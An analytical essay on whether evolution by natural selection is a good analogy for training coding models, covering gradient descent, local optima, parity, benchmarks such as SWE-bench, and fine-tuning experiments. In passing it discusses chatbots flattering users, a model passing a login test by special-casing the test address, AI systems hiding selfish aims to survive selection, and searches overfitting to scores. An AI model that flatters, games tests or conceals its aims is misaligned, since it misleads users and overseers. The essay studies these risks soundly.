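Natural selection gave humans brains that learn, and a programmer learns most of what she knows after birth. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain which changes twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. This relies on a guess that a single change to a brain is worth at least as much as a whole generation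 of selection.

Pope disputes the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did. He argues that the human leap happened because culture removed an unusual bottleneck, the loss of everything each generation had learned, and that AI training has no bottleneck of that size. He doesn't argue that gradient descent can't produce general intelligence. But if he's right about humans, natural selection produced learners who needed a culture before they could become competent programmers.

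Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, therefore proposes a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He compares the genome with the code that engineers write to train a model, and a person's lifetime of learning with the training.

| Human intelligence | Yudkowsky's comparison | Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers |
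| Genome | Weights | Code for the network and its training |
| Learning during a lifetime | What the trained model does in use | Gradient descent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | What the trained model does in use | What the trained model does in use |

Byrnes's comparison creates a problem for the claim that gradient descent is no weaker than natural selection. CuriousApe11 (2023) points out in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, that a simple process can produce a complicated one. Natural selection is simple, but the learning process it produced in the brain may not be. If gradient descent is the counterpart of that learning process, the simplicity of natural selection is no reason to think that something as simple as gradient descent can produce general intelligence.

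Byrnes is more optimistic about simple learning methods. He thinks learning rests on a few general principles, such as expecting to see again what one has seen before. He also regards GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as strong evidence that a learning method people designed and understand can learn common sense. In his answer to CuriousApe11, he mentions a rival school of thought, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that gives lifetime learning a smaller role. If they are right, more of the mind's design is in the genes, and comparing genes with weights makes more sense.

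Byrnes also stresses that people never stop learning. A programmer who fixes the login bug on Monday remembers it on Tuesday, while a model with fixed weights remembers it only if the harness gives it notes. He thinks general intelligence may depend on continuing to learn while working on a problem. If so, a system that includes gradient descent could be generally intelligent even if the finished weights alone are not. Charlie Steiner, answering the same question, suggests that evolution may become the better comparison for systems that learn how to learn. A model trained by reinforcement learning on long runs in a harness is a modest example, because training favours weights that use well what the model learns during the run.

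### Other differences between evolution and training

Gradient descent gets much more information from each trial than evolution does. Mutations are random, and an organism's success or failure reflects the combined effect of all its genes. A training step calculates a separate slope for every weight, assuming the others stay fixed, and then changes all the weights at once. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* confuses these two operations when it describes gradient descent as changing one weight at a time. In simplified models, selection on small mutations also moves a population up the fitness slope on average, though it needs far more trials.

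The same essay argues that natural selection could produce minds that search more easily than language model training can. A search repeats the same operation on many candidates. A neuron can fire millions of times, so a mutation that changes how neurons develop can create a repeating process all at once. In a standard language model, the calculation for each new token passes through each layer of weights only once, so the network would need a separate copy of the operation for every repetition. This limits what the network can do before it writes a token, but it limits a whole answer much less, because the network runs again for every token and can read what it has already written.

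Natural selection can change the brain's whole structure, whereas gradient descent can only adjust the weights of a network that engineers have already designed. If that network is too small for general intelligence, no amount of training will help.

The environments differ too, and some of the differences favour training. Shulman and Bostrom argue that nature is often a poor place to evolve intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy, and where life is very dangerous, an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. A designer can instead use gradually harder tests. Language models also start from text that records centuries of human discoveries. That should make general intelligence easier to reach, but it also means that some of the credit for a model's abilities belongs to people who planned and experimented. Human evolution is a clearer example of what blind search can do,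 because there was no earlier intelligence to copy.

Because of these differences, gradient descent could be as good as natural selection at producing general intelligence in one training run and hopeless in another. To succeed, it would need a suitable network and a task on which general intelligence lowers the loss. Human evolution shows that a blind process can produce a mind under some conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

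Human evolution is even weaker evidence about what training on tickets will produce. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells alive today, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans. Natural selection produced all these organisms, but almost none have a brain. Similarly, a ticket-to-code model may lack general intelligence even if gradient descent can produce it. If most new tickets resemble old ones, memorizing fixes might lower the loss almost as much as general intelligence would.

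### Why hill-climbing might favour wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares make a separate argument that hill-climbing tends to produce wants. They compare a series of increasingly flexible systems in *The Road to Wanting*, another page on their book's website. They use "wanting" to mean roughly what this discussion has called a behavioural want.

The argument starts with a thermostat that turns on the heating below 70°F and the cooling above 74°F. It keeps the house comfortable in many kinds of weather. But if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heating runs forever, because the thermostat can't learn that its actions aren't working.

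A digger wasp is a little more flexible. When she brings a cricket to her burrow, she leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check for problems. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again. Fabre reported repeating this forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what happened in either wasp's brain, but the one that changed her routine behaved more as if she wanted the cricket inside.

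The last example is a beaver, which may have a big enough brain to pursue a broad aim like stopping a leak. If the first twigs it uses are rotten and break, it can probably learn from this and fetch different ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection favours animals further along the series because they can overcome more kinds of obstacle at each stage. Even a little planning has to be useful, they argue, because a bigger brain uses more energy and a mouse's would otherwise have stayed as small as a spider's. Similarly, a driver who has learned the map can plan new routes, while one who has memorised "sharp left at the gas station" can follow only that route.

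The beaver is a weaker example than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are speculating about it, and a footnote in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on their site, reports studies in which beavers plugged holes when they heard running water but ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced. The beavers seem to have been reacting to the noise rather than wanting a watertight dam. Similarly, a coding model might seem to be working towards correct software when it has only learned what to do after an error message.

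The argument also depends on obstacles that a fixed routine can't handle. If a routine nearly always works, flexibility uses resources without much benefit. Supervised fine-tuning presents no such obstacles, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning in a harness is closer to the wasp's situation. Commands fail in unexpected ways, and runs score higher when the model finds another way to pass the tests. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, reinforcement learning of this kind should produce stronger behavioural wants than supervised fine-tuning does, and researchers can test that.

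### Why animals want proxies for fitness

In biology, "fitness" is an organism's success in passing on its genes. Natural selection favours fitness, but animals want other things, such as food and sex. These are proxies for fitness, meaning that they correlated with it in the environment where the wants evolved.

Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain why evolution produced urges rather than plans to have offspring. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of such a plan would have to understand winter, hunger and mating, and how they are connected. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any squirrel had a brain like that. An urge to hide nuts is much simpler, and it helps immediately. The same reasoning applies to our taste for sugar, since connecting sweetness to an existing pleasure system takes a much smaller change than giving an animal a concept of nutrition.

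A proxy can fail when the environment changes. Sweet foods were usually nutritious for our ancestors, but many sold today are not. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and most don't feel that this defeats the purpose of sex.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals, so humans can't have disobeyed it. That's true, but we can state the argument without giving evolution a goal, by saying that a process that favours some measure can produce creatures that don't want to maximise that measure. Byrnes dislikes the broader comparison with evolution but accepts this point, and thinks evolution is a perfectly good example of it.

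Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent. They suggest that chatbots flatter people because training often rewarded flattery, leaving them with an urge to flatter that is something like a squirrel's urge to hoard. Pope replies that human evolution was a special case because natural selection let brains learn for billions of steps from rewards that didn't refer to fitness. He thinks no sensible developer would train an AI system in a comparable way.

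Language models also differ from squirrels in the concepts they have. No squirrel had a concept of fitness that natural selection could have attached a desire to. A pretrained model was trained on a great deal of text about why people want to log in to things, so fine-tuning might be able to attach a want to the right concept. This removes one cause of proxy goals, the lack of the right concept, but they could still arise because training doesn't separate the right goal from a proxy. If working software and passing tests always go together in training, a model gets the same score whichever of them it wants, and it has probably learned about both in pretraining.

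### Selective breeding as a closer comparison

Critics of the comparison with natural selection say that training is more like selective breeding, because developers choose a model's tickets, tests and rewards, whereas nobody chose the environment in which squirrels evolved.

Boudry and Friederich develop this idea in reply to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that competition would make AI systems selfish. Hendrycks uses a standard definition, on which natural selection happens whenever individuals vary, the variation affects how much they reproduce, and offspring inherit it. Breeding meets this definition too, but its results can be very different, because a breeder decides which animals reproduce. People have often killed dogs that attacked humans, or stopped them from breeding, so many breeds are gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich warn that domestication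 doesn't guarantee safety, since other breeders set out to produce fighting dogs and succeeded.

A team training a ticket-to-code model can steer it much as a breeder steers a breed. If the model learns to pass the login test by letting in the test address without looking it up, the team can add tests with other addresses and train it again. Nobody guided the evolution of squirrels this way. The breeding comparison therefore weakens the case for expecting a model to want survival or power just because evolved animals often do.

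Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers are in the position of natural selection, not of an engineer, because they don't know which structures inside a model produce its behaviour. But breeders aren't engineers either, and they shaped dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. They could select only for what they noticed, though, so a dog that bit people only when its owner was away might still be allowed to breed. As Darwin wrote in a passage quoted by Boudry and Friederich, man "can act only on external and visible characters". Developers who score only a model's output have the same problem.

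Boudry and Friederich consider an AI system that hides selfish aims to survive selection. They reply that the system must already have those aims, so hiding them can't explain where they came from. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose argument requires selection itself to produce selfishness. But it doesn't help a developer whose model acquired an unwanted aim some other way, such as from a badly designed reward.

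Dogs bred for particular tasks also still want things. Some border collies try to herd children, which their breeders probably didn't intend. But breeders started with wolves, which already had wants, so this example doesn't establish whether selecting for a task creates wants where there were none. Fine-tuning similarly starts with a pretrained model that can already write characters who pursue goals. Training on tickets may strengthen one of those characters without having to create a new want.

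## What hill-climbing can and cannot find

The argument from human evolution assumes that gradient descent is no weaker than natural selection in the relevant respects. The equations for a single step of each process look almost identical, and under certain assumptions, mutation and selection on average follow the same path as gradient descent. But search by small improvements fails in well-understood ways, and the hill-climbing claim is only interesting if a feasible search can avoid those failures.

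### One generation and one training step

An equation named after the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande predicts how far the average of a trait will move in one generation. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, use it in this form:

change in mean trait = genetic variance × slope of log mean fitness

The genetic variance measures how much individuals differ in ways their offspring inherit. The slope is how fast the logarithm of the population's average fitness rises as the average trait rises.

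Suppose four birds have beaks 9, 10, 10 and 11 mm deep. They leave 4, 5, 5 and 6 offspring, and each offspring has exactly its parent's beak depth. The mean depth is 10 mm, and the variance is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Each extra millimetre brings one more offspring, and the average is 5, so the slope of log mean fitness is 1/5 = 0.2. The equation predicts a change of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 mm. The 20 offspring have beaks totalling 202 mm, so their mean depth is 10.1 mm, as predicted.

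The gradient descent update is

change in weight = −learning rate × slope of the loss

If the slope of the loss is −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.1. The sign flips only because training lowers a loss, while selection raises fitness. Genetic variance plays the same role in selection as the learning rate does in training, so a population whose beaks are all the same depth can't evolve deeper ones until a mutation appears, however useful deeper beaks would be.

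The two equations differ more when there are several traits. The variance then becomes a matrix, which also records how traits vary together. If birds with deeper beaks tend to have longer legs, with a covariance of 0.3, selection for deeper beaks alone also lengthens the legs by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 mm. Plain gradient descent, by contrast, does not change a weight whose slope is zero. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* points out that traits in nature often fail to evolve as predicted, or evolve in the opposite direction, because of correlations with traits that nobody measured.

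Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, treats both updates as cases of one formula:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the slope, and the metric rescales the step. For a population, the metric is the matrix of variances, while for plain gradient descent it is a constant. The bias covers extras such as momentum, which carries over some of the previous step. Many other learning methods also fit the formula, including Bayesian updating. Frank describes it as a way of dividing change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis. Because the formula fits nearly every learning method, we can't use it to predict what any of them will find.

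Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, takes the resemblance more literally, comparing an organism's genes to a network's weights and its traits to the activity of the network's neurons. His derivation of Lande's equation assumes that offspring resemble their parents on average and that fitness varies almost linearly across the population's range of variation. He argues that the kind of learning algorithm evolution resembles depends on how random fluctuations in fitness relate to genetic variation. He says nobody has measured those fluctuations directly, so this part of the comparison is speculative.

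### When random mutation follows the slope

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, take a single network and add to every weight a small random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the loss U falls, they keep the change. If it rises by ΔU, they keep the change with probability exp(−β ΔU), so a higher β makes them less likely to keep it. They prove that as σ becomes very small, the weights on average follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

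For example, if the slope of the loss is −0.2 for some weight, with σ = 0.1 and β = 10, then the learning rate is 0.05 and the weight rises by about 0.01 per attempt on average. A typical mutation is ten times as large, so we can learn almost nothing about the slope from a single attempt. Over thousands of attempts, the random parts largely cancel and the small average movement adds up.

If the search keeps only changes that don't raise the loss, as Cotra's noughts and crosses player does, it still heads downhill, but its average progress no longer depends on the slope's steepness. It averages about 0.4σ of progress per attempt, however many weights there are. The mutation's length is about σ times the square root of the number of weights, so with a billion weights, only about one part in 80,000 of that length becomes progress. The two methods can therefore have the same average direction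 but need vastly different amounts of search.

Whitelam and colleagues' proof doesn't cover populations, and they say that more complicated evolutionary methods don't correspond to simple gradient descent. They compare their result to the proofs that a large enough network can represent any smooth function. Those proofs help us understand a tool but don't necessarily suggest how to solve a given problem.

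Another proof tries to get closer to biology. A parent divides into a perfect copy and a slightly mutated one, and the fitter of the two is more likely to found the next generation. On average, the mutations that survive point straight up the slope of fitness. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Fitness depends only on the genome and never changes.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers.
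- Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction.
- Only one or two individuals exist at a time, and they never mix genes.

A looser version allows a large population that exchanges genes, but every mutation must eventually spread to everyone or die out, so no new species can form.

Critics object that "equivalence" is too strong a word. The mutations in the proof are independent, whereas in real training the randomness comes from which examples are in the batch, so two weights that matter for the same examples tend to move together. Critics also argue that the result was inevitable, because if mutations have no preferred direction and only fitness distinguishes one small step from another, the average step must point along the slope. Defenders reply that practical training methods also differ from each other in their noise and step sizes, and nobody objects to calling them all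 gradient methods.

I think the critics are right about the word, but the proofs show that mutation and selection can follow a slope without calculating it. The bigger problem for the argument from human evolution is that the proofs' assumptions leave out how real fitness depends on rivals, parasites and prey that are also evolving, which is quite possibly part of why intelligence evolved. *Adaptive landscapes genetic distance and the evolution of quantitative characters* derives the uphill rule assuming that selection doesn't depend on how common each type is, and even then the matrix of variances changes as the population does.

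A changing environment can also move the best trait value while the population is still climbing towards it. In the models that Kopp and Matuszewski review, a population stays a constant distance behind a steadily moving optimum. If the optimum moves too fast, the population falls so far behind that it dies out, even though selection keeps pushing it in the right direction.

### Stuck on a small hill

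A hill-climber can also stop at a local optimum, which is better than everything nearby but worse than something further away. Suppose the login page has 100 users. Stray spaces don't affect 70 of them. Another 20 have a space at the end of their stored address, but they can log in because their browsers fill in the same space. The remaining 10 have a clean stored address but type a space by accident.

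| Remove spaces from what users type? | Remove spaces from stored addresses? | Users who can log in |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 90 |
| Yes | No | 80 |
| No | Yes | 70 |
| Yes | Yes | 100 |

Making both changes lets everyone in, but either change alone locks more people out. A hill-climber that makes one change at a time and rejects anything worse will stay at 90.

Biological populations have the same problem. *Expected time for random genetic drift of a population* (Lande, 1985) models a population with two available ecological niches. When selection is appreciable, the population is likely to stay near its initial fitness peak for a very long time, because only random genetic drift can carry it through the region of lower fitness to the other peak.

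Local optima are probably less of a problem for large networks than the login example suggests. A network is at a local minimum only if the loss rises in every direction. If the loss were equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, independently of the others, the chance of this with just 100 directions would be about 1 in 10³⁰. The directions aren't independent, so the figure means little, but a search with billions of adjustable weights usually has more ways to improve than one with two yes-or-no choices.

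### No slope to follow

Sometimes there is no hill at all until the search reaches the answer. The parity of some bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Here are all the cases for three bits:

| Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

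Whether bit 1 is 0 or 1, the parity is 1 in two of the four possible cases, so knowing bit 1 alone doesn't help predict the parity. The same is true of the other bits, and even of any two bits together.

A simple predictor might give each bit a weight, add up the weights of the bits that are 1, and turn the total into a probability. If all its weights start at 0, it predicts 0.5 every time. The slope of the loss for the first bit's weight is the average of (prediction − answer) × first bit, and the four cases where the first bit is 1 contribute −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. These add up to zero. The same happens for the other weights, so gradient descent on all eight cases never changes any of them.

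Parity is unusual in this respect. Compare it with the rule "all three bits are 1", and suppose that a search builds up its guess by adding one bit at a time:

| Bits in the guess | Agreement with "all three are 1" | Agreement with "an odd number are 1" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 50% |
| One | 62.5% | 50% |
| Two | 87.5% | 50% |
| Three | 100% | 100% |

Every correct addition improves the guess in the middle column. In the last column nothing helps until the guess is complete.

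With three bits, a search can find the rule by trying every possibility, and a network with a middle layer of neurons can learn it fairly easily. If the answer is instead the parity of an unknown 30 bits out of 60, there are about 10¹⁷ possible sets, and a guess with 29 of the bits right is no more accurate than a coin flip. Yet someone who treats each example as an equation can solve the problem with school algebra from about 70 examples.

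Pass-or-fail tests can create the same kind of flat landscape for a coding model. If reinforcement learning samples 16 patches for a ticket and each has a 1 in 10 chance of passing, there is an 81% chance that at least one passes and gives training something to reinforce. That chance falls to about 1 in 60,000 if each patch has a one in a million chance, and a nearly correct patch gets the same reward as nonsense. This is one reason to start reinforcement learning from a model that already writes plausible code. Scoring patches by their resemblance to the developer's patch, as Wei and colleagues did, restores a slope, but following it doesn't always lead to working software.

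### How long the climb can take

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which behaviours natural selection could reach in a realistic amount of time. He imagined an ideal rule that gives the best response to every situation. An organism's performance is how well its rule correlates with the ideal one. Mutation produces variants, and selection picks among them after a limited number of trials. A class of rules is evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal while the population and number of generations grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. At size 60, polynomial growth might mean 60² = 3,600 generations, whereas exponential growth might mean 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸.

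When all inputs are equally likely, rules like "all of these bits are 1" are evolvable in Valiant's sense, but parity rules like "an odd number of these bits are 1" aren't. Vitaly Feldman showed that the evolvable classes are exactly those that a learner can learn from only estimates of how well its guesses correlate with the right answer. This limits what blind selection can find, but it doesn't show whether general intelligence is within that limit. Since humans evolved their abilities, either those abilities can be reached by many small rewarded steps or our ancestors were very lucky.

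In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), Artem Kaznatcheev showed that evolution can also be limited by the time it takes to reach a peak. On some landscapes with a single peak, selection takes an exponentially long path uphill. On others, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computation, no evolutionary process can reach even a local peak in a reasonable time. A path of 2⁶⁰ improvements would take more than 36 billion years at one improvement per second.

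A population on such a landscape can still keep getting fitter for as long as it exists, because it never runs out of improvements. A coding model doesn't need to reach the lowest possible loss either. But the result undermines the assumption that an organism or network found by a long search must be the best one nearby.

### Theorems that say almost anything is learnable

Other theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *On the universality of deep learning* (2020), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that if any efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, such as parity, then some neural network trained by gradient descent can learn it efficiently too.

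The theorem doesn't contradict the results about parity, because the training is different. In the theorem, each step uses only one example or a few, so the change to the weights can record which bits were 1 in those examples. Abbe and Sandon design the network and its starting weights so that these changes carry out the steps of another algorithm, such as the algebra that solves parity. They show that their result no longer holds if each step averages the slope over a very large number of examples, which removes the information about individual examples.

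So the designer has already supplied the algorithm, and gradient descent is closer to running it than to searching for one. It is surprising that gradient descent can be made to do this, but that is no reason to expect an ordinary network with random starting weights to discover the same algorithm by itself.

Eran Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) covers a setting closer to that of language models. Malach proves that even very simple next-token predictors can learn any function a computer can calculate efficiently, if the training text includes the intermediate steps. His term for the number of intermediate steps a problem needs is "length complexity".

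Parity shows why the steps help. For a row of 60 bits, the training text could give the running parity after each bit rather than only the final answer. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 it would read 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, so the model has just four cases to learn, and it can apply them 60 times instead of computing the answer in one step.

The condition matters a great deal for a ticket-to-code model, because its training pairs leave out the developer's intermediate steps. Records of successful runs in a harness are much closer to what Malach's theorem requires, because they include searches, failed tests and second attempts. But those records exist only if a person or system could already complete the tasks.

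### Why "can be learned" doesn't mean "will be learned"

Results like these don't settle what a trained model contains, though people sometimes quote them as if they did. A proof that a network can represent a function shows that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them. A proof that gradient descent can learn the function is stronger, but it holds only for a particular network, starting point and supply of examples.

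The training data may also fit more than one function. Suppose that bit 3 is 0 in every training example. The parity of all three bits and the parity of the first two then fit the examples equally well, although they disagree whenever bit 3 is 1, which is half of all possible inputs. Both have the same training loss, so what the network learns depends on its design and starting weights. Similarly, if every stray space in a test suite comes at the end of the address, code that removes spaces only at the end will pass.

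The theorems remove the objection that gradient descent could never produce general intelligence because it only follows slopes. No one has shown that following slopes rules it out, but no theorem proves that lowering the next-token loss on ten thousand tickets would produce it.

### Keeping the failures

A search can get out of a dead end by keeping some of the worse candidates. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that does this with coding agents, in the engineers' sense of a language model in a harness. The system evolves the harness, meaning the tools, prompts and procedures around the model, while the model's weights stay fixed.

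The search starts with one agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Any agent in the archive can be picked, with a probability that depends on its score and on how many working offspring it already has. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of coding tasks, proposes a new feature, and writes that feature into its own code. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

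After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on a checked subset of SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had developed, among other things, tools for viewing and editing parts of a file and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

The archive would also help with the login example. It would keep the version that lets in only 80 users, and a later round could add the second change and reach 100. Something similar happened on SWE-bench, where two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that rejected every drop in score would have discarded them.

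Zhang and colleagues also ran the search without an archive, and it did worse. The comparison is limited, because that version always built on its latest agent, even after a bad change. A hill-climber that returned to its best agent so far would have been a stronger baseline. Some of the dips in score may also be due to chance. On 60 tasks, an agent that would solve 40% in the long run will often score 6 percentage points too high or too low.

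The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. When the researchers put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agents from the SWE-bench search, the first agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. With the same model in the agents from the Polyglot search, the score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of the changes found in the Polyglot search may have suited the weaknesses of the model used in that search.

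The Darwin Gödel Machine's search is also guided by a language model, which proposes every change after reading about what went wrong. The model learned to do this from text written by people who plan. The system is therefore good evidence that keeping weaker variants can help, but it gives little evidence about what random mutation or gradient descent could do alone.

Keeping many variants is also wasteful. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four other systems in which language models rewrite programs and a score determines which ones to build on. Most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program, whose line of descent was typically only four to six steps long. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

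Pelleriti and colleagues also checked whether higher scores meant better programs by testing solutions to programming contest problems on cases the search had never used. For two of the four systems, at least 30% of the problems checked showed overfitting. On one problem, a system improved its public score while its rating on the hidden cases fell by 1,610 points. An archive can help a search escape a local optimum, but it can't help if raising the score doesn't make the programs better.

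## Experiments that fine-tune models on code

Theory doesn't settle what a network learns from tickets, but researchers have run this kind of training many times and tested the results. They may find a changed skill, where the model gets better or worse at something. They may find a changed disposition, where the model chooses differently among things it could already do, such as mentioning a security hole or keeping quiet about it. Or they may find a behavioural want, where the model pursues a goal despite obstacles. People often cite evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

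### SWE-Llama

SWE-Llama, from 2023, is close to a pure ticket-to-code model, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Jimenez and colleagues trained versions with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each training prompt included code only from the files that the developer had changed.

Their test, SWE-bench, has 2,294 tickets from 12 projects, none of which supplied training data. A patch resolves a ticket if it fits the existing code and then passes the project's tests, including at least one that failed before the developer's fix. Jimenez and colleagues ran the test both with prompts containing the files that the developer had changed, as in training, and with prompts containing files that a text search chose.

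| Model | Resolved, given the right files | Resolved, given files from a text search |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Llama 13B | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude 2 | 4.8% | 2.0% |

The search often missed the right files, so both models were bound to do worse. But SWE-Llama's successes fell by more than 80%, while those of Claude 2, a general chatbot from Anthropic, fell by about 60%. Jimenez and colleagues suspect that SWE-Llama's drop was larger because it had learned to edit every file it received. That was always correct in training, but most of the files the search returned didn't need editing.

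Fine-tuning taught the model to write patches in the right format. When the models were given files from the search, 54% of the larger model's patches could be applied to the existing code, compared with 43% of Claude 2's. Many of them still didn't work. For one ticket about Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation, SWE-Llama found the right function but made it behave as if an optional setting were always on.

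This is a change in the model's skill, and the skill is brittle. The experiment couldn't have shown whether the model would keep pursuing a goal when it met obstacles, because the model wrote one patch per ticket and got no feedback on whether the patch worked.

### What has happened to SWE-bench since

Scores have risen a lot since then but have become harder to interpret. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tickets that engineers had checked by hand. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

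OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tickets that one of the company's models couldn't solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the ticket never mentions, so a correct fix would fail unless the model happened to choose the same name.

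The other reason is that the models' training data included some of the answers. In one ticket, which resembles the login example, a username check wrongly accepted names that ended in a line break. Given the ticket's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the fix, down to the line numbers. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of at least some tickets or their fixes. A high score may therefore partly reflect memorized fixes.

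OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. On its 731 public tickets, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the Pro tickets are also broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some have tests that reject working patches, which lowers the pass rate, and others have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which raises it.

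Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the SWE-bench Verified benchmark "Flawed" on its page of the same name. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that anyone who publishes a ranking should include an audit trail, with checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaned-up set of tickets.

The flaws matter most when someone uses a score to judge how good a model is. They matter less when an experiment compares one model before and after training, because both versions are scored on the same flawed tests and had the same chance to memorise answers in pretraining. Most of the results below are such comparisons.

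### Why imitation gives little practice in recovering from mistakes

If a system gets 99% of its steps right and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it completes 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

People have often used this calculation to argue that language models can't do long tasks, but it only shows that they will make mistakes. Programmers make mistakes all day and fix most of them, so it matters much more whether models can fix theirs.

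Imitation is weak here because, with teacher forcing, the model never continues from its own mistakes during training, and a finished patch doesn't include the developer's wrong turns. If the model leaves out the brackets after `strip`, it has to continue from code of a kind that almost never appeared in its fine-tuning data. It may then be right much less than 99% of the time, and each further mistake makes the code even less like that data.

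We can roughly model this by assuming that, at each step, a system that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong and a system that has gone wrong has some fixed chance of getting back on track.

| Chance of getting back on track at each step | Expected number of steps spent off track, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 100% | 1 |

Halving the rate of mistakes without any ability to recover from them would only reduce the 37 to about 22. Even a poor ability to recover would reduce it by more.

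Real mistakes aren't independent, and many departures from the developer's text are harmless, such as a different variable name. Pretraining data also includes forum threads and other writing in which people notice and correct their errors, so a model trained by imitation can learn something about recovery. The people training it can add records of runs that include a failed test and a second attempt. But it learns almost nothing about recovery from tickets and finished patches alone. Reinforcement learning gives it practice, because it has to continue from its own output and scores higher if it corrects its mistakes.

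This is another reason to expect weaker behavioural wants from imitation than from reinforcement learning.

### SWE-RL

Wei and colleagues tested reinforcement learning and imitation on the same model. For SWE-RL, they copied 4.6 million code projects from GitHub and matched them with records of developers' comments and actions between 2015 and August 2024. After removing changes made by bots and every project in SWE-bench, they had about 11 million usable pull requests. They trained the model on those that fixed a reported bug.

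Training started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general model from Meta already trained to follow instructions. At each of 1,600 training steps, the model wrote 16 patches for each of 32 tickets, for a total of about 820,000 patches. Each patch's score depended on how closely it resembled the developer's.

The training method, called GRPO, compares patches for the same ticket. It takes each score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. A patch with a positive result becomes more likely, and one with a negative result becomes less likely. Here is the calculation for a group of three patches for the login ticket, with invented scores:

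| Patch | Works? | Score for resemblance | Result after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's fix | Yes | 1.00 | +0.73 |
| The same fix without the brackets | No | 0.99 | +0.68 |
| A working fix written in a different way | Yes | 0.60 | −1.41 |

In this group, training would encourage the broken patch and discourage a working one. Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their score may stop the model from exploring different solutions that work equally well. They also tried giving a patch a score of 1 if it matched the developer's exactly and 0 otherwise. The model almost never produced an exact match, so its average score stayed near zero, and it learned less.

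The trained model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time for an openly documented model of its size. Some of that score came from the software around the model. For each ticket, the model wrote 500 patches, and a program chose one using tests the model also wrote. With 20 patches per ticket, the score was 33.6%.

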